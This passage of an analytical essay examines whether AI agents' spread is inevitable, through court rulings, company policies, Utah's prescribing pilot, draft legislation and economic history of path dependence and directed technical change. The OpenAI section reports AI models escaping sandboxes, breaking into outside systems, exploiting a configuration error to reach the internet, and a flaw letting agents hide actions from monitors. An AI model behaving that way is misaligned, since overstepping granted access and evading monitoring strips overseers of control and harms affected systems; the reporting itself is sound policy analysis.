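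Amazon's block has not held so far, although the lawsuit continues in the lower court. The ruling concerned a preliminary ban under the federal hacking law and its Californian counterpart, so *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agents. The ruling doesn't oblige a retailer to make its site easy for agents to use, and Congress could change the law.

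Amazon cited security risks, but it also had commercial reasons to resist agents. Perplexity remarked that agents do not look at Amazon's advertisements, and a shop that sells advertising loses some of that revenue when software browses for customers. If Amazon had won, customers who wanted to use an agent on its site might have had to use one that Amazon supplied or approved, the "bowling-shoe" arrangement that Shahidi and colleagues warn about. The judges' interpretation of the word "access" determined whose agents customers could use there, though demand for agents would have been the same whichever side won.

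The court's reading also favours agents that act at a user's direction. According to Engadget, the court relied on the fact that Comet needs that direction to shop on Amazon. The ruling would be much less help to an agent that held its own money and bought goods on its own account, because there would be no user to count as the visitor.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic had gained unauthorised access to outside systems after someone accidentally left the models connected to the internet.

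OpenAI responded by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in August, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October without an internet connection, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

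OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The September pause lasted less than a month, so the continuing costs may matter more. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for safety monitoring at 20%. If that applied to all of OpenAI's development, the same budget would pay for 83% as much development (1/1.2), and a rival with an equal budget and no monitoring would gain on OpenAI every year.

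The pause ended, but some of its restrictions remain. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that frontier training is still done without live internet access, that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of use, and that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its standards. Such restrictions can still fail. The Straits Times reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

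These events show that a leading developer can stop for a short time while its rivals carry on, but they are weak evidence about longer restraint. OpenAI's policies suggest that it takes competition seriously. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI has since asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules and backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments. A company that wants to be careful without falling behind its rivals has good reason to ask for rules that apply to everyone, though a large company may also welcome rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow.

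The pauses also did little to limit the agents that customers already had. They slowed the development of new agents, but a furniture maker could use its purchasing agent as before throughout September.

### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* that would limit what its models may do once they are in use. The draft requires models to accept interruption, correction and shutdown and to stay within the scope that people have authorised, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Both the business that deploys a model and the user can customise it, but neither can switch these requirements off. Under the draft, a model that breaks the rules to finish a task has failed at the task, as Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*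 explains.

The draft code allows AI agents to be active participants. A purchasing agent could spend a $50,000 budget without consulting anyone, as long as it kept to the budget and stopped when told. The code rules out the most extreme form of participation, legal personhood, for Microsoft's models. It also bars them from setting their own goals or widening a task beyond what someone has authorised.

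Microsoft says it would give up some capability, generality or autonomy to keep human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*. It has not had to do so yet, because it has not trained any model on the code. It plans to revise the draft after a six-week public consultation and use it from 2027. The code covers only MAI models, which Microsoft develops itself, and the company was still asking the public how to handle systems of several agents. The real test of its commitment will come if customers start to prefer a competitor's agent because it stops to ask less often.

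### Utah's prescribing pilot

In most of medicine, the law already requires a licensed person to make the decision, so a government that wants to use agents has to loosen that requirement. Utah has begun to do this in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that began on 5 October, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other treatments for the skin. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

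The AI system thus moves from acting with approval to acting on its own at thresholds that officials set in advance. The reviews cover enough patients to catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If the physicians found no serious errors among 100 patients, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 3%. With 500 patients, the limit would fall to 0.6%. An error that affected one patient in a thousand would have a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500. That risk is reasonable for acne cream, but it would be much bigger if a state used the same thresholds for heart drugs.

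The scheme takes up physicians' time, mostly at the beginning. After two months, nobody can know whether the limits will hold. Companies may press for a longer list of drugs or fewer checks, and if the pilot goes well they will have a good argument. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not yet passed a law setting such terms nationwide. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

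The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, would do the most to change the incentives around agents. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a purchasing agent broke into a supplier's computer to find out the supplier's lowest price, the developer might have to pay. Developers would then have a reason to charge more for agents with wide authority, or to build in approval steps that customers can't remove. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

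Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028. If large companies kept adopting agents at the pace in McKinsey's survey, about two-thirds would be scaling them by then. Lawmakers would find it harder to require approvals at companies that had already dismissed the staff who gave them.

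### Short delays or lasting terms

A determinist can treat these cases as brief interruptions. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, Amazon lost in court, Microsoft's code is not yet binding, and Utah is relaxing its supervision on a schedule. Over roughly the same period, the share of large companies scaling agents rose by 13 percentage points. None of these decisions permanently took an agent away from a customer, and nothing in the figures suggests that large companies are about to reduce their use of agents.

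But the number of agents is a poor measure of how much authority they have. OpenAI's models now train without the internet, a court has made an agent's right to enter a shop depend on its user's instructions, and Utah's officials decided that a doctor would stop approving prescriptions in advance at the hundredth patient. Other people could have decided each of these differently, with the same technology and much the same profits at stake. The best-known cases may also understate how much restraint there is, because newspapers don't report it when a finance director refuses to let an agent move money.

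Adoption could therefore keep rising while people continue to decide the terms, so counting agents cannot show whether their arrival as active participants is inevitable. It would be more useful to track the share of agents' spending that goes through without a person's approval, in the same companies over several years and by payment size. If competition removes human approval, that share should rise towards 100% even for large payments, and fastest where companies compete hardest on price. The share should level off, at different levels in places with different rules, if rules and design choices matter more. Payment companies are well placed to collect these figures because some already require an agent to identify itself and tie its payments to an approved invoice.

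Researchers could also study what happens after a limit ends. Suppose that from 2027 one state lets agents make payments above $5,000 without approval, and its neighbour waits until 2029. If the limit only caused a delay, adoption in the neighbouring state should follow the same path two years later and eventually catch up, but if the limit changed how companies organise their work, a gap should remain long after it ends. The two cases look almost the same in the first year or two, when few companies anywhere have changed their habits, so a pilot or pause from autumn 2026 cannot yet distinguish them.

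Finally, someone needs to ask the roughly four in ten smaller organisations without agents why they have none. They may have weighed the risks and declined, or they may place too few orders to recover the set-up cost. Only those that turned down a real advantage count as examples of restraint, and their sales over the next few years would show what that decision cost them.

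## How early choices lock in a technology

If a gap between two states outlasted the rule that caused it, that would be path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones. Puffert's *Path Dependence* illustrates this with railway track. On more than half of the world's railway routes, the rails are 4 feet 8½ inches apart. This gauge comes from a group of horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. He kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for railways elsewhere. Most engineers have favoured a wider gauge, and Stephenson's rivals for the contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches.

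The original track and wagons wore out long ago, but the gauge survived because new track had to fit existing wagons and new wagons had to fit existing track. Each new line built to the gauge also made it more useful to neighbouring lines. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. It can produce lock-in, where switching to another technology is too costly for any single adopter.

### A race between two technologies

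The standard model of this process comes from economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time, in random order. Half of the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each user takes whichever technology is worth more to her when she arrives, and keeps it.

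For a user who prefers B, let b be the value of B and a the value of A before anyone has adopted either. Each earlier user of a technology adds s to its value. She takes A if

a + s · n_A > b + s · n_B

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier users. Rearranging gives

n_A − n_B > (b − a) / s

If b is 10, a is 8 and s is 0.1, she chooses A once it leads by more than 20 users. With 80 users of A and 60 of B, both are worth 16 to her. With 81 users of A, it is worth 16.1, so she chooses it despite her natural preference for B. People who prefer A choose it too, so from then on every new user chooses A. Likewise, if B leads by more than 20, every new user chooses B.

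Until then, each new user moves the lead up or down by one, like a running count of heads minus tails. If users keep arriving, enough in a row will eventually share a preference to end the race, whatever the lead. Lock-in is therefore certain, but which technology wins depends on the order in which users arrive. On average, it takes 441 users (21²) for one technology to get 21 ahead.

| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Gain from choosing A, for a user who prefers B |
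|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −2 |
| 10 | 74% | −1 |
| 20 | 98% | 0 |
| 21 | 100% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100% | 8 |
| 500 | 100% | 48 |

The last column shows that lock-in deepens as A's lead grows. A tiny subsidy would persuade the next user to take B when A is 21 ahead, but the subsidy would have to be worth more than 48 when A is 500 ahead.

Chance matters less when a majority prefers one technology. If 55% of users prefer B, A wins only about 1.5% of the time. But stronger increasing returns give chance more influence. If each user adds 0.5 instead of 0.1, later users all choose whichever technology leads by more than 4 users, and A wins 27% of the time even though 55% still prefer B.

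Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Users then turn to whichever technology is behind, and the two end up sharing the market whatever order users arrive in. They can also share it if increasing returns run out early. If a technology stopped gaining value after its first 15 users, A would never be worth more than 9.5 to someone who prefers B, so she would never switch.

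The winning technology can also be worse for users overall. In another of Arthur's examples, which Puffert reproduces, all users have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first user chooses A, which makes it more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. Yet if 100 people had all chosen B, their total benefit would have been 1,885, compared with 1,495 for A.

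### The dispute over the typewriter

The best-known historical case is the QWERTY keyboard layout. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriter jammed when its metal typebars clashed. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the clashes. At the start of the 1880s there were probably only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals soon sold typewriters that avoided typebar clashes altogether. One rival layout's main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

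Touch typing came next, and its developers adapted it to QWERTY from the start. David identifies three conditions that turned a small lead into lock-in. First, a typist's training had to match her employer's machine. Second, each employer who bought QWERTY machines gave typists more reason to learn the layout, and each trained typist gave employers more reason to buy them. Third, typists found it hard to unlearn a layout, whereas manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY.

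David concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments in which the cost of retraining typists on the Dvorak layout, patented in 1932, was recovered within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. They cited three other studies in which Dvorak typists were 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster. Puffert agrees that they showed that the most dramatic claims for Dvorak rested on dubious experiments.

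Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, replies that even a small advantage would normally let a product beat its rivals, unless something stopped people from switching. Suppose retraining takes a typist 100 working hours and makes her 5% faster. She would have to type for about 2,100 hours to recover that time, or roughly two years at four hours per working day. Many typists would sensibly stay with QWERTY, even if they would have chosen Dvorak had both been equally common when they learned to type.

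Kay also found that QWERTY was about as good a solution to the jamming problem as its designers could have managed in 1873. This weakens the popular story that the layout was an arbitrary accident, but it supports path dependence because QWERTY stayed in use after the jamming problem disappeared.

### When a bad outcome is a mistake

In a later paper, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

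- In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when two technologies are equally good.
- In the second degree, people later regret the choice but could not have known better when they made it.
- In the third degree, people end up with a worse outcome even though they could have recognised and achieved a better one.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common but argue the third is rare, because someone can usually profit by preventing the mistake. In Arthur's second example, an owner of B could pay the first 20 users a total of about 63 to make B as attractive as A. For the next 80 users, B would be worth 948 more in total than an unused A, and the owner could charge them for part of that advantage. Arthur's model leaves out such owners and assumes users can't wait for a technology to improve.

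Liebowitz and Margolis apply this reasoning to video recorders. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. JVC's rival format, VHS, used a larger cassette that held more tape. When RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine in 1977, Betamax could record for only two hours, and VHS overtook it within months. Betamax's large early lead did not protect it because it lacked the longer recording time many buyers wanted.

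Increasing returns still contributed to the result. Puffert cites research by Cusumano and colleagues showing that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so and expected it to win. Video shops later stocked more films in the more popular format, which helps explain why Sony withdrew Betamax instead of keeping a small share of the market.

Britain's small coal wagons are a stronger example of a costly outcome. According to Scott's research, as described by Puffert, larger wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, regulations protected those owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The small wagons remained until the government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

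Whether this mistake was avoidable depends on what it would have cost to change the ownership rules earlier, and Scott did not calculate that. Puffert argues that even an unavoidable loss can be large and worth studying. David also argues, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, that critics have misjudged what path dependence implies for policy.

The criticism seriously weakens the claim that markets often keep an inferior technology when a better one is within easy reach, but it has much less force against the claim that history can determine which of several workable technologies wins. Even the mildest form of path dependence contradicts the strong determinist view, because efficiency can't explain why one of two equally good layouts won.

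### How water-cooled reactors became the standard

Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, dominate nuclear power. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the early years, partly because they could also produce plutonium for weapons. But the US Navy wanted reactors for submarines, and Admiral Hyman Rickover strongly favoured pressurised water. The navy tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine *Seawolf*, but that reactor proved less reliable.

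The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this military work gave light-water reactors their decisive lead. As Puffert describes Cowan's argument, American officials cared more about quickly demonstrating peaceful uses of nuclear technology during the Cold War than about finding the most efficient design. Engineers then gained experience with light-water reactors, which made those reactors the sensible choice for later plants.

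Manufacturers also sold 14 early plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017). The low prices led many electricity companies to underestimate what later plants would cost. They ordered most of the plants that now exist before anyone had reliable figures on what the first ones cost to build and run.

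This complicates the argument that a technology's owner can prevent a bad choice by subsidising early users. A subsidy can help a good technology overcome a slow start, but it can also make an expensive one look cheap. Subsidies lead to a better choice only if the seller knows which technology is better, or if buyers can distinguish the subsidised price from the real cost.

Cowan thought that other reactor designs might have proved better than light water if they had been developed as much. This is plausible but very hard to test, because none of them were. Canada continued with heavy-water reactors, so the American choice did not bind every country. Britain built gas-cooled reactors for decades but opened a light-water plant in 1995, which suggests that light water had real advantages by then, though these may have come partly from engineers' greater experience with it.

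Regulators also locked in light-water reactors by writing detailed rules around them. The developer of a different design must now prove that the reactor works and persuade regulators to change the rules. Nuclear Engineering International suggests that alternatives could start in smaller markets, such as industrial heat or waste management, where they would compete less directly with established reactors.

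### The Collingridge dilemma

The electricity companies learned what reactors cost only after they had ordered them. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the early motor car. A British royal commission considered its most serious problem to be the dust it raised from untarred roads.

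One response is to pay for flexibility before knowing whether it will be needed. Suppose the furniture maker is connecting its purchasing agent to a payment system. Replacing the system later would cost $10,000, but spending an extra $2,000 now would reduce that to $3,000. The extra spending is worthwhile if the chance of having to switch is above about 29% (2,000/7,000).

Flexibility can be worthwhile for a whole industry at a lower probability of switching than for a single company. If the furniture maker's switch forces 50 suppliers to spend $500 each on new connections, it costs them $25,000 that the furniture maker doesn't count. If the flexible version also avoided that cost, it would save $32,000 in total and be worth buying at any probability above about 6%. Each company may therefore spend too little on flexibility.

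The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. People can foresee some problems, and a small trial such as Utah's prescribing pilot can reveal others before many users depend on the technology. But such a trial can't show what happens when most clinics have stopped training people to do the work themselves.

### What could lock in agents

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that early choices about AI's design, training data and governance will have lasting effects on later systems. He gives the example of releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rather than offering models only through the developer's own service. He discusses AI in general and does not measure increasing returns. For agents, four likely sources of lock-in are payment and identity systems, interfaces, lost skills and liability rules.

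**Payment and identity.** A system that lets an agent prove who it represents and pay a bill becomes more useful as more suppliers accept it. Suppose the furniture maker saves $100 a year for each of its suppliers on the same system, and system B's fraud protection is worth $2,000 a year more to the company than system A's. By the rule in Arthur's model, the company will choose A if more than 20 more of its suppliers accept A than accept B (2,000/100).

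Only the furniture maker's own suppliers matter in this calculation, so different industries could settle on different systems, as regions did with railway gauges. But software is often easier to convert than track. If a $500-a-year program let users of B trade fully with suppliers on A, the furniture maker could keep B no matter how far ahead A was. A converter would be much less useful for establishing an agent's identity, because the supplier has to trust whoever vouches for the agent, as well as read the message.

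Hadfield and Koh describe another possible source of increasing returns. Agents that can read one another's source code could cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, since each could check how the other would respond. They would need a shared standard for disclosing and verifying code, and that standard would become more valuable with each company that used it. The result is theoretical, and businesses may be reluctant to show competitors how their agents negotiate.

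Agents such as Perplexity's Comet use websites designed for people. As long as agents work this way, a person can take over from them. That could change if suppliers rebuild their systems for agents instead of people. Suppose a telephone order desk costs $30,000 a year and handles 6,000 orders, or $5 per order. If agents take over nine-tenths of the orders and the desk's annual cost stays the same, each remaining order costs $50. The supplier would probably close the desk, and even customers who had avoided agents would then need one.

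AI agents could persist because people had lost the skills needed to work without them, whereas QWERTY persisted because typists had a skill they did not want to replace. If 15% of a company's experienced buyers leave each year and it trains no replacements, 44% remain after five years and 20% after ten. The company could hire buyers from elsewhere, but this would be hard if its rivals had also stopped training them. Meng's model and Mitchell and colleagues' review both give reasons to expect skills to decline, but neither measures how quickly this is happening at companies that use agents.

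Once courts decide who is liable for an agent's mistakes, companies write contracts and insurers set prices on that basis. Changing the rule later would disrupt those arrangements. A liability rule could lock in restrictions on agents as easily as it could lock in their use. If insurers began to demand human approval for payments above $5,000, companies might design their products and jobs around that threshold, and the requirement could remain long after agents had become more reliable. The ruling on Amazon and Perplexity is too recent and too narrow to show a lasting effect.

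Of the four, payment systems are the clearest case for increasing returns in 2026, because buyers and sellers already need compatible ones. But widely accepted card networks were valuable before agents existed. An agent that pays by card benefits from the network without necessarily making agents more valuable to anyone else.

The adoption figures also show little sign of strong increasing returns between companies. If large companies' use of agents made agents much more useful to their suppliers, adoption should have spread to smaller businesses, but McKinsey's survey found growth only among large ones. This is weak evidence, because suppliers may take longer than a year to respond, and high set-up costs could keep smaller businesses from adopting agents even as the benefit grows.

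A better test would follow the suppliers of a large company that adopts an agent payment system for reasons unrelated to those suppliers, such as a decision by its foreign parent. If the suppliers then adopt compatible agents faster than similar firms that sell to other customers, the system probably has increasing returns. Researchers would also need to check whether the suppliers gained from joining or only complied with an important customer's demands.

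### Open at the start, hard to reverse later

Path dependence weakens the claim that one outcome was fixed from the start. In Arthur's first example, technology A has only a 50% chance of winning before anyone chooses, but it is certain to win once it leads by 21 users. Someone who saw only the outcome might conclude that A was always going to win. The same model also supports the claim that an outcome can become very hard to reverse, because each new user gives the next one more to lose by choosing differently.

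Path dependence matters more when the options are similarly good. If agents are much better than tools for nearly every company, they will spread whatever the order of adoption. But if many companies would do about equally well with or without a human check on their largest orders, early products, contracts and court rulings could decide which arrangement becomes standard.

The standard could also differ from place to place. Jedlička expects AI to develop along different paths in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ. He also suggests that workers and firms that depend on AI could become a political bloc that defends its expansion. A similar bloc could form to defend restrictions, for instance if many people earned their living by approving agents' decisions.

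Lock-in can end when users can switch together. In 1886, railway companies across the American South converted thousands of miles of track in about two days, mostly by moving one rail three inches inwards. They had planned the change together and wanted to exchange traffic with the North. Spain still uses its own gauge on much of its network, and Puffert reports that an estimated cost of $5 billion has ruled out conversion.

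Giving up agents could be slower than moving a rail, even if every company agreed. The furniture maker could cancel its agent's access to the bank account in a minute, but it would still need people who knew how to buy hinges and suppliers who would answer the phone. If its rivals gave up their agents too, they would all be competing for the same few experienced buyers.

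## How policy and design change a technology's direction

Undoing a widespread technology is slow and expensive, so people who want a different kind of agent have the most influence while several designs still compete. Arthur's model starts with two finished technologies and leaves out the engineers, customers and governments that decided what those technologies would be. Historians and sociologists have studied such decisions in detail, and economists have worked out when government intervention can have a lasting effect.

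### When a design counts as finished

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, argued that a new technology has "interpretative flexibility", meaning that different social groups see it differently. In one of their examples, young sportsmen of the 1870s admired the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and took nerve to ride. Many women and older men saw it as dangerous because it could throw them over the handlebars, which gave manufacturers a reason to try lower bicycles.

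The disagreement ends in what Pinch and Bijker call closure, when the groups that matter stop seeing the design as a problem. John Dunlop, for example, offered his air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration, and few people liked the tyre's looks, but the racers accepted it once it proved faster, according to UMSL's summary of the theory, *The Social Construction*. Design work stops when the relevant groups accept that a product works for them, not when it works in some objective sense, according to *The Social Construction of Technology*.

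Physics still limits which designs people can agree on, because air-filled tyres did make bicycles faster. Some groups also have much more say than others. In the dispute over Perplexity's shopping agent, Perplexity saw the agent as a customer's browser and Amazon saw it as software accessing its site without permission, but shoppers were not a party to the case.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

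Machine tools such as lathes cut metal into parts. Until the 1940s, skilled machinists guided most of them by hand and so could influence how fast the work went. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) compared two ways of automating these tools that gave control to different people.

The first was record-playback, which General Electric and a few smaller firms developed in 1946–47. A machinist made one part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing the tape back produced identical parts. The second was numerical control. A programmer in an office turned the blueprint into a mathematical description of the cutter's path, and then into coded instructions for the machine. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working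 machine three years later.

Numerical control won, and Noble attributes much of its success to military money. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on it between 1949 and 1959. At first only one toolmaker invested its own funds. Then the Air Force agreed to pay for over 100 machines in aircraft factories, and toolmakers rushed to develop them. The Air Force also pressed for a common programming language, APT, which could guide a cutter along five axes. APT needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers, which most small workshops couldn't afford. Noble argues that making APT the standard held back simpler languages for a decade.

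British experience supports his point about the military customer. Hamilton (1997) studied four British projects from the mid-1950s to build automatic controllers for machine tools. The expected market never appeared, and the companies abandoned all the early projects.

Noble accepts that record-playback had technical limits. It couldn't make some of the complex parts the Air Force wanted, and it was expected to save less on templates and other tooling. But he also found that managers wanted to take control away from machinists, who in 1946 had led the biggest strike in General Electric's history. One person at a demonstration of record-playback asked instead for a machine that would "do what we say, not what we do". A General Electric engineer told Noble that record-playback left control of speed and output with the machinist, whereas numerical control gave it to management.

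Managers got less control than they wanted. Cutters wear down, castings bend and programs contain mistakes, so companies soon found that they needed skilled operators on the new machines. Operators often set the speed dial to 70% or 80% of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130%. Others locked the dials, but then operators couldn't make the corrections needed to produce good parts.

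Noble also compared two factories with similar products, similar numbers of employees and the same types of computer-controlled machines. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, operators were not allowed to edit the programs. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators routinely edited them, and a programmer approved the corrected version. Norway's metalworkers' union was unusually powerful. In 1971 it had hired the government's computing centre to research the new technology, and it later won a formal right to take part in decisions about new systems. Noble thought Lynn lost quality and running time by locking operators out. Two factories are too few to measure that loss, but the comparison shows that the machines didn't determine who programmed them.

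Noble expanded the study into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984). Most academic reviews were favourable, but the labour historian David Brody called the book dogmatic and saw a gap between what the military wanted and what corporations wanted, according to *David F. Noble* (*Technology and Culture*, 2011). Merritt Roe Smith, a historian of technology, praised the research but thought Noble had neglected economic explanations.

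B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-making company, objected in The New York Review of Books that small workshops had embraced numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. He had never seen the change succeed without an experienced machinist in charge, who now planned the cutting as well as doing it. He also claimed that about 90% of the machines were in small workshops. The journalist James Fallows replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with over 100 employees had 60% of the numerically controlled machines. That contradicts Kuttner's figure, but those plants also had 60% of all machine tools. Numerical control therefore no longer seemed to favour large plants by then, as prices had fallen and small shops were catching up.

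Later research supports Noble's view that the technology left room for choice, but not the claim that workers generally lost skills. *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), which used a 1986–87 survey of 21 American manufacturing industries, found that the technology and the product market alone did not determine whether machinists could write programs. Machinists had the most opportunity to do so in small plants owned by small firms. In *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, Kelley found that office and shop-floor workers shared control. German companies were more likely than American ones to have the same person program and operate a machine.

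Competition therefore allowed several ways of dividing authority to coexist for years, but it did not preserve record-playback, the design that had built the machinist's role into the technology. By the 1980s that design was gone, and companies were choosing who would have authority over numerically controlled machines.

### What makes one kind of research pay

The Air Force redirected the machine-tool industry by creating a market. The theory of directed technical change explains more generally how profits and policy influence what people invent. Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a set of lecture notes, compares the value of inventing a machine for skilled workers (H) with the value of inventing one for unskilled workers (L):

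V_H / V_L = (p_H / p_L)^(1/β) · (H / L)

V is the value of an invention, and p is the price of the goods each group makes. H and L are the numbers of workers, and β, between zero and one, measures how much production depends on labour rather than machines.

Inventors earn more by improving the production of expensive goods (the price effect) and by making inventions that more people can use (the market-size effect). Acemoglu (2002) explains that the price effect favours inventions for scarce workers, while the market-size effect favours inventions for abundant ones.

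The two effects work in opposite directions, because having more skilled workers also makes their goods more plentiful and cheaper. Which effect is stronger depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily skilled and unskilled workers can replace each other. If existing technology stays the same, doubling the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers multiplies the relative value of inventing for skilled workers by 2^((σ − 1)/σ). That value rises by 41% if σ is 2 and falls by half if σ is 0.5.

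A government can change a technology's direction by buying a product to enlarge its market, taxing it to reduce its profits, or paying for research directly. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues asked how long such policies must last to move an economy from dirty to clean technology. In their model, researchers work on whichever technology is more profitable, and each improvement builds on earlier ones. Dirty technology starts with better machines and a larger market, so without intervention researchers keep improving it until the environment collapses.

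| How well clean inputs can replace dirty ones | What prevents disaster |
|---|---|
| Very well | Temporary taxes and research subsidies |
| Only moderately well | Permanent intervention |
| Badly, because production needs both | An end to long-run growth |

In the first case, clean technology eventually becomes good enough that researchers stay with it without help. In the second, they may also stay with it, but a growing economy still uses more and more dirty inputs. The two cases are separated by an elasticity of 1/(1 − α), where α measures how much production depends on machines. If α is one-third, that elasticity is 1.5.

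Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining a carbon tax with research subsidies, because a tax high enough to redirect research by itself would do unnecessary economic damage. They also find that delay is expensive because it lengthens the transition. Suppose dirty technology is twice as productive as clean technology, and whichever one researchers work on improves by 2% a year. If they all switch to clean technology now, it catches up in 35 years. If they wait ten years, dirty technology will be 2.4 times as productive and catching up will take another 45 years, so clean technology will catch up 20 years later than if they had switched now.

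There is some evidence that prices redirect invention. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that air conditioners became cheaper while energy prices were stable, then more energy-efficient after oil prices jumped. A study of American patents from 1970 to 1994 found that energy prices affected the number of energy-saving inventions.

### How subsidies made solar power cheap

Solar power is the best-known case of such a change. Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but in the mid-1970s panels still cost about $100 per watt in today's money. They were practical on satellites and in remote places, but too expensive for ordinary roofs.

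Governments paid people to use solar panels. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels on a large scale in 1994. In 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of new panels about 51 euro cents for each kilowatt-hour they produced over 20 years, more than three times what households paid for electricity. The guaranteed price fell in steps for later installations. Chinese manufacturers built huge factories to meet the demand, and by 2019 panels cost less than 40 cents per watt.

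The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the world's total capacity doubled. Capacity grew from about 1 gigawatt in 2000 to about 1,000 in 2022. That is about ten doublings, which at that rate would cut the price by about 89%. Early buyers therefore made panels cheaper for later ones, although some of the fall came from cheaper silicon and research that would have happened anyway.

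Spain and China show why it matters when a subsidy ends. Spain cut its generous support in 2008, when solar power still couldn't compete without it, and new installations collapsed the next year. China stopped national subsidies for most new solar plants in 2021. It installed about 55 gigawatts of solar power that year, 87 in 2022 and 217 in 2023. Chinese solar companies still had other help, including cheap loans, so this was not a pure market test, but the continued growth is what the theory predicts once a subsidised technology has caught up.

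Redirecting the technology was expensive. German electricity customers paid a surcharge for renewable energy that peaked at almost 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017 and lasted until 2022. Much of the benefit went abroad, because every country could buy the cheaper panels. This makes such subsidies less attractive to any one government, but it also lets a few governments change the technology everywhere. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly found, in the working-paper version of their study, that regulation in rich countries alone may be enough if clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes.

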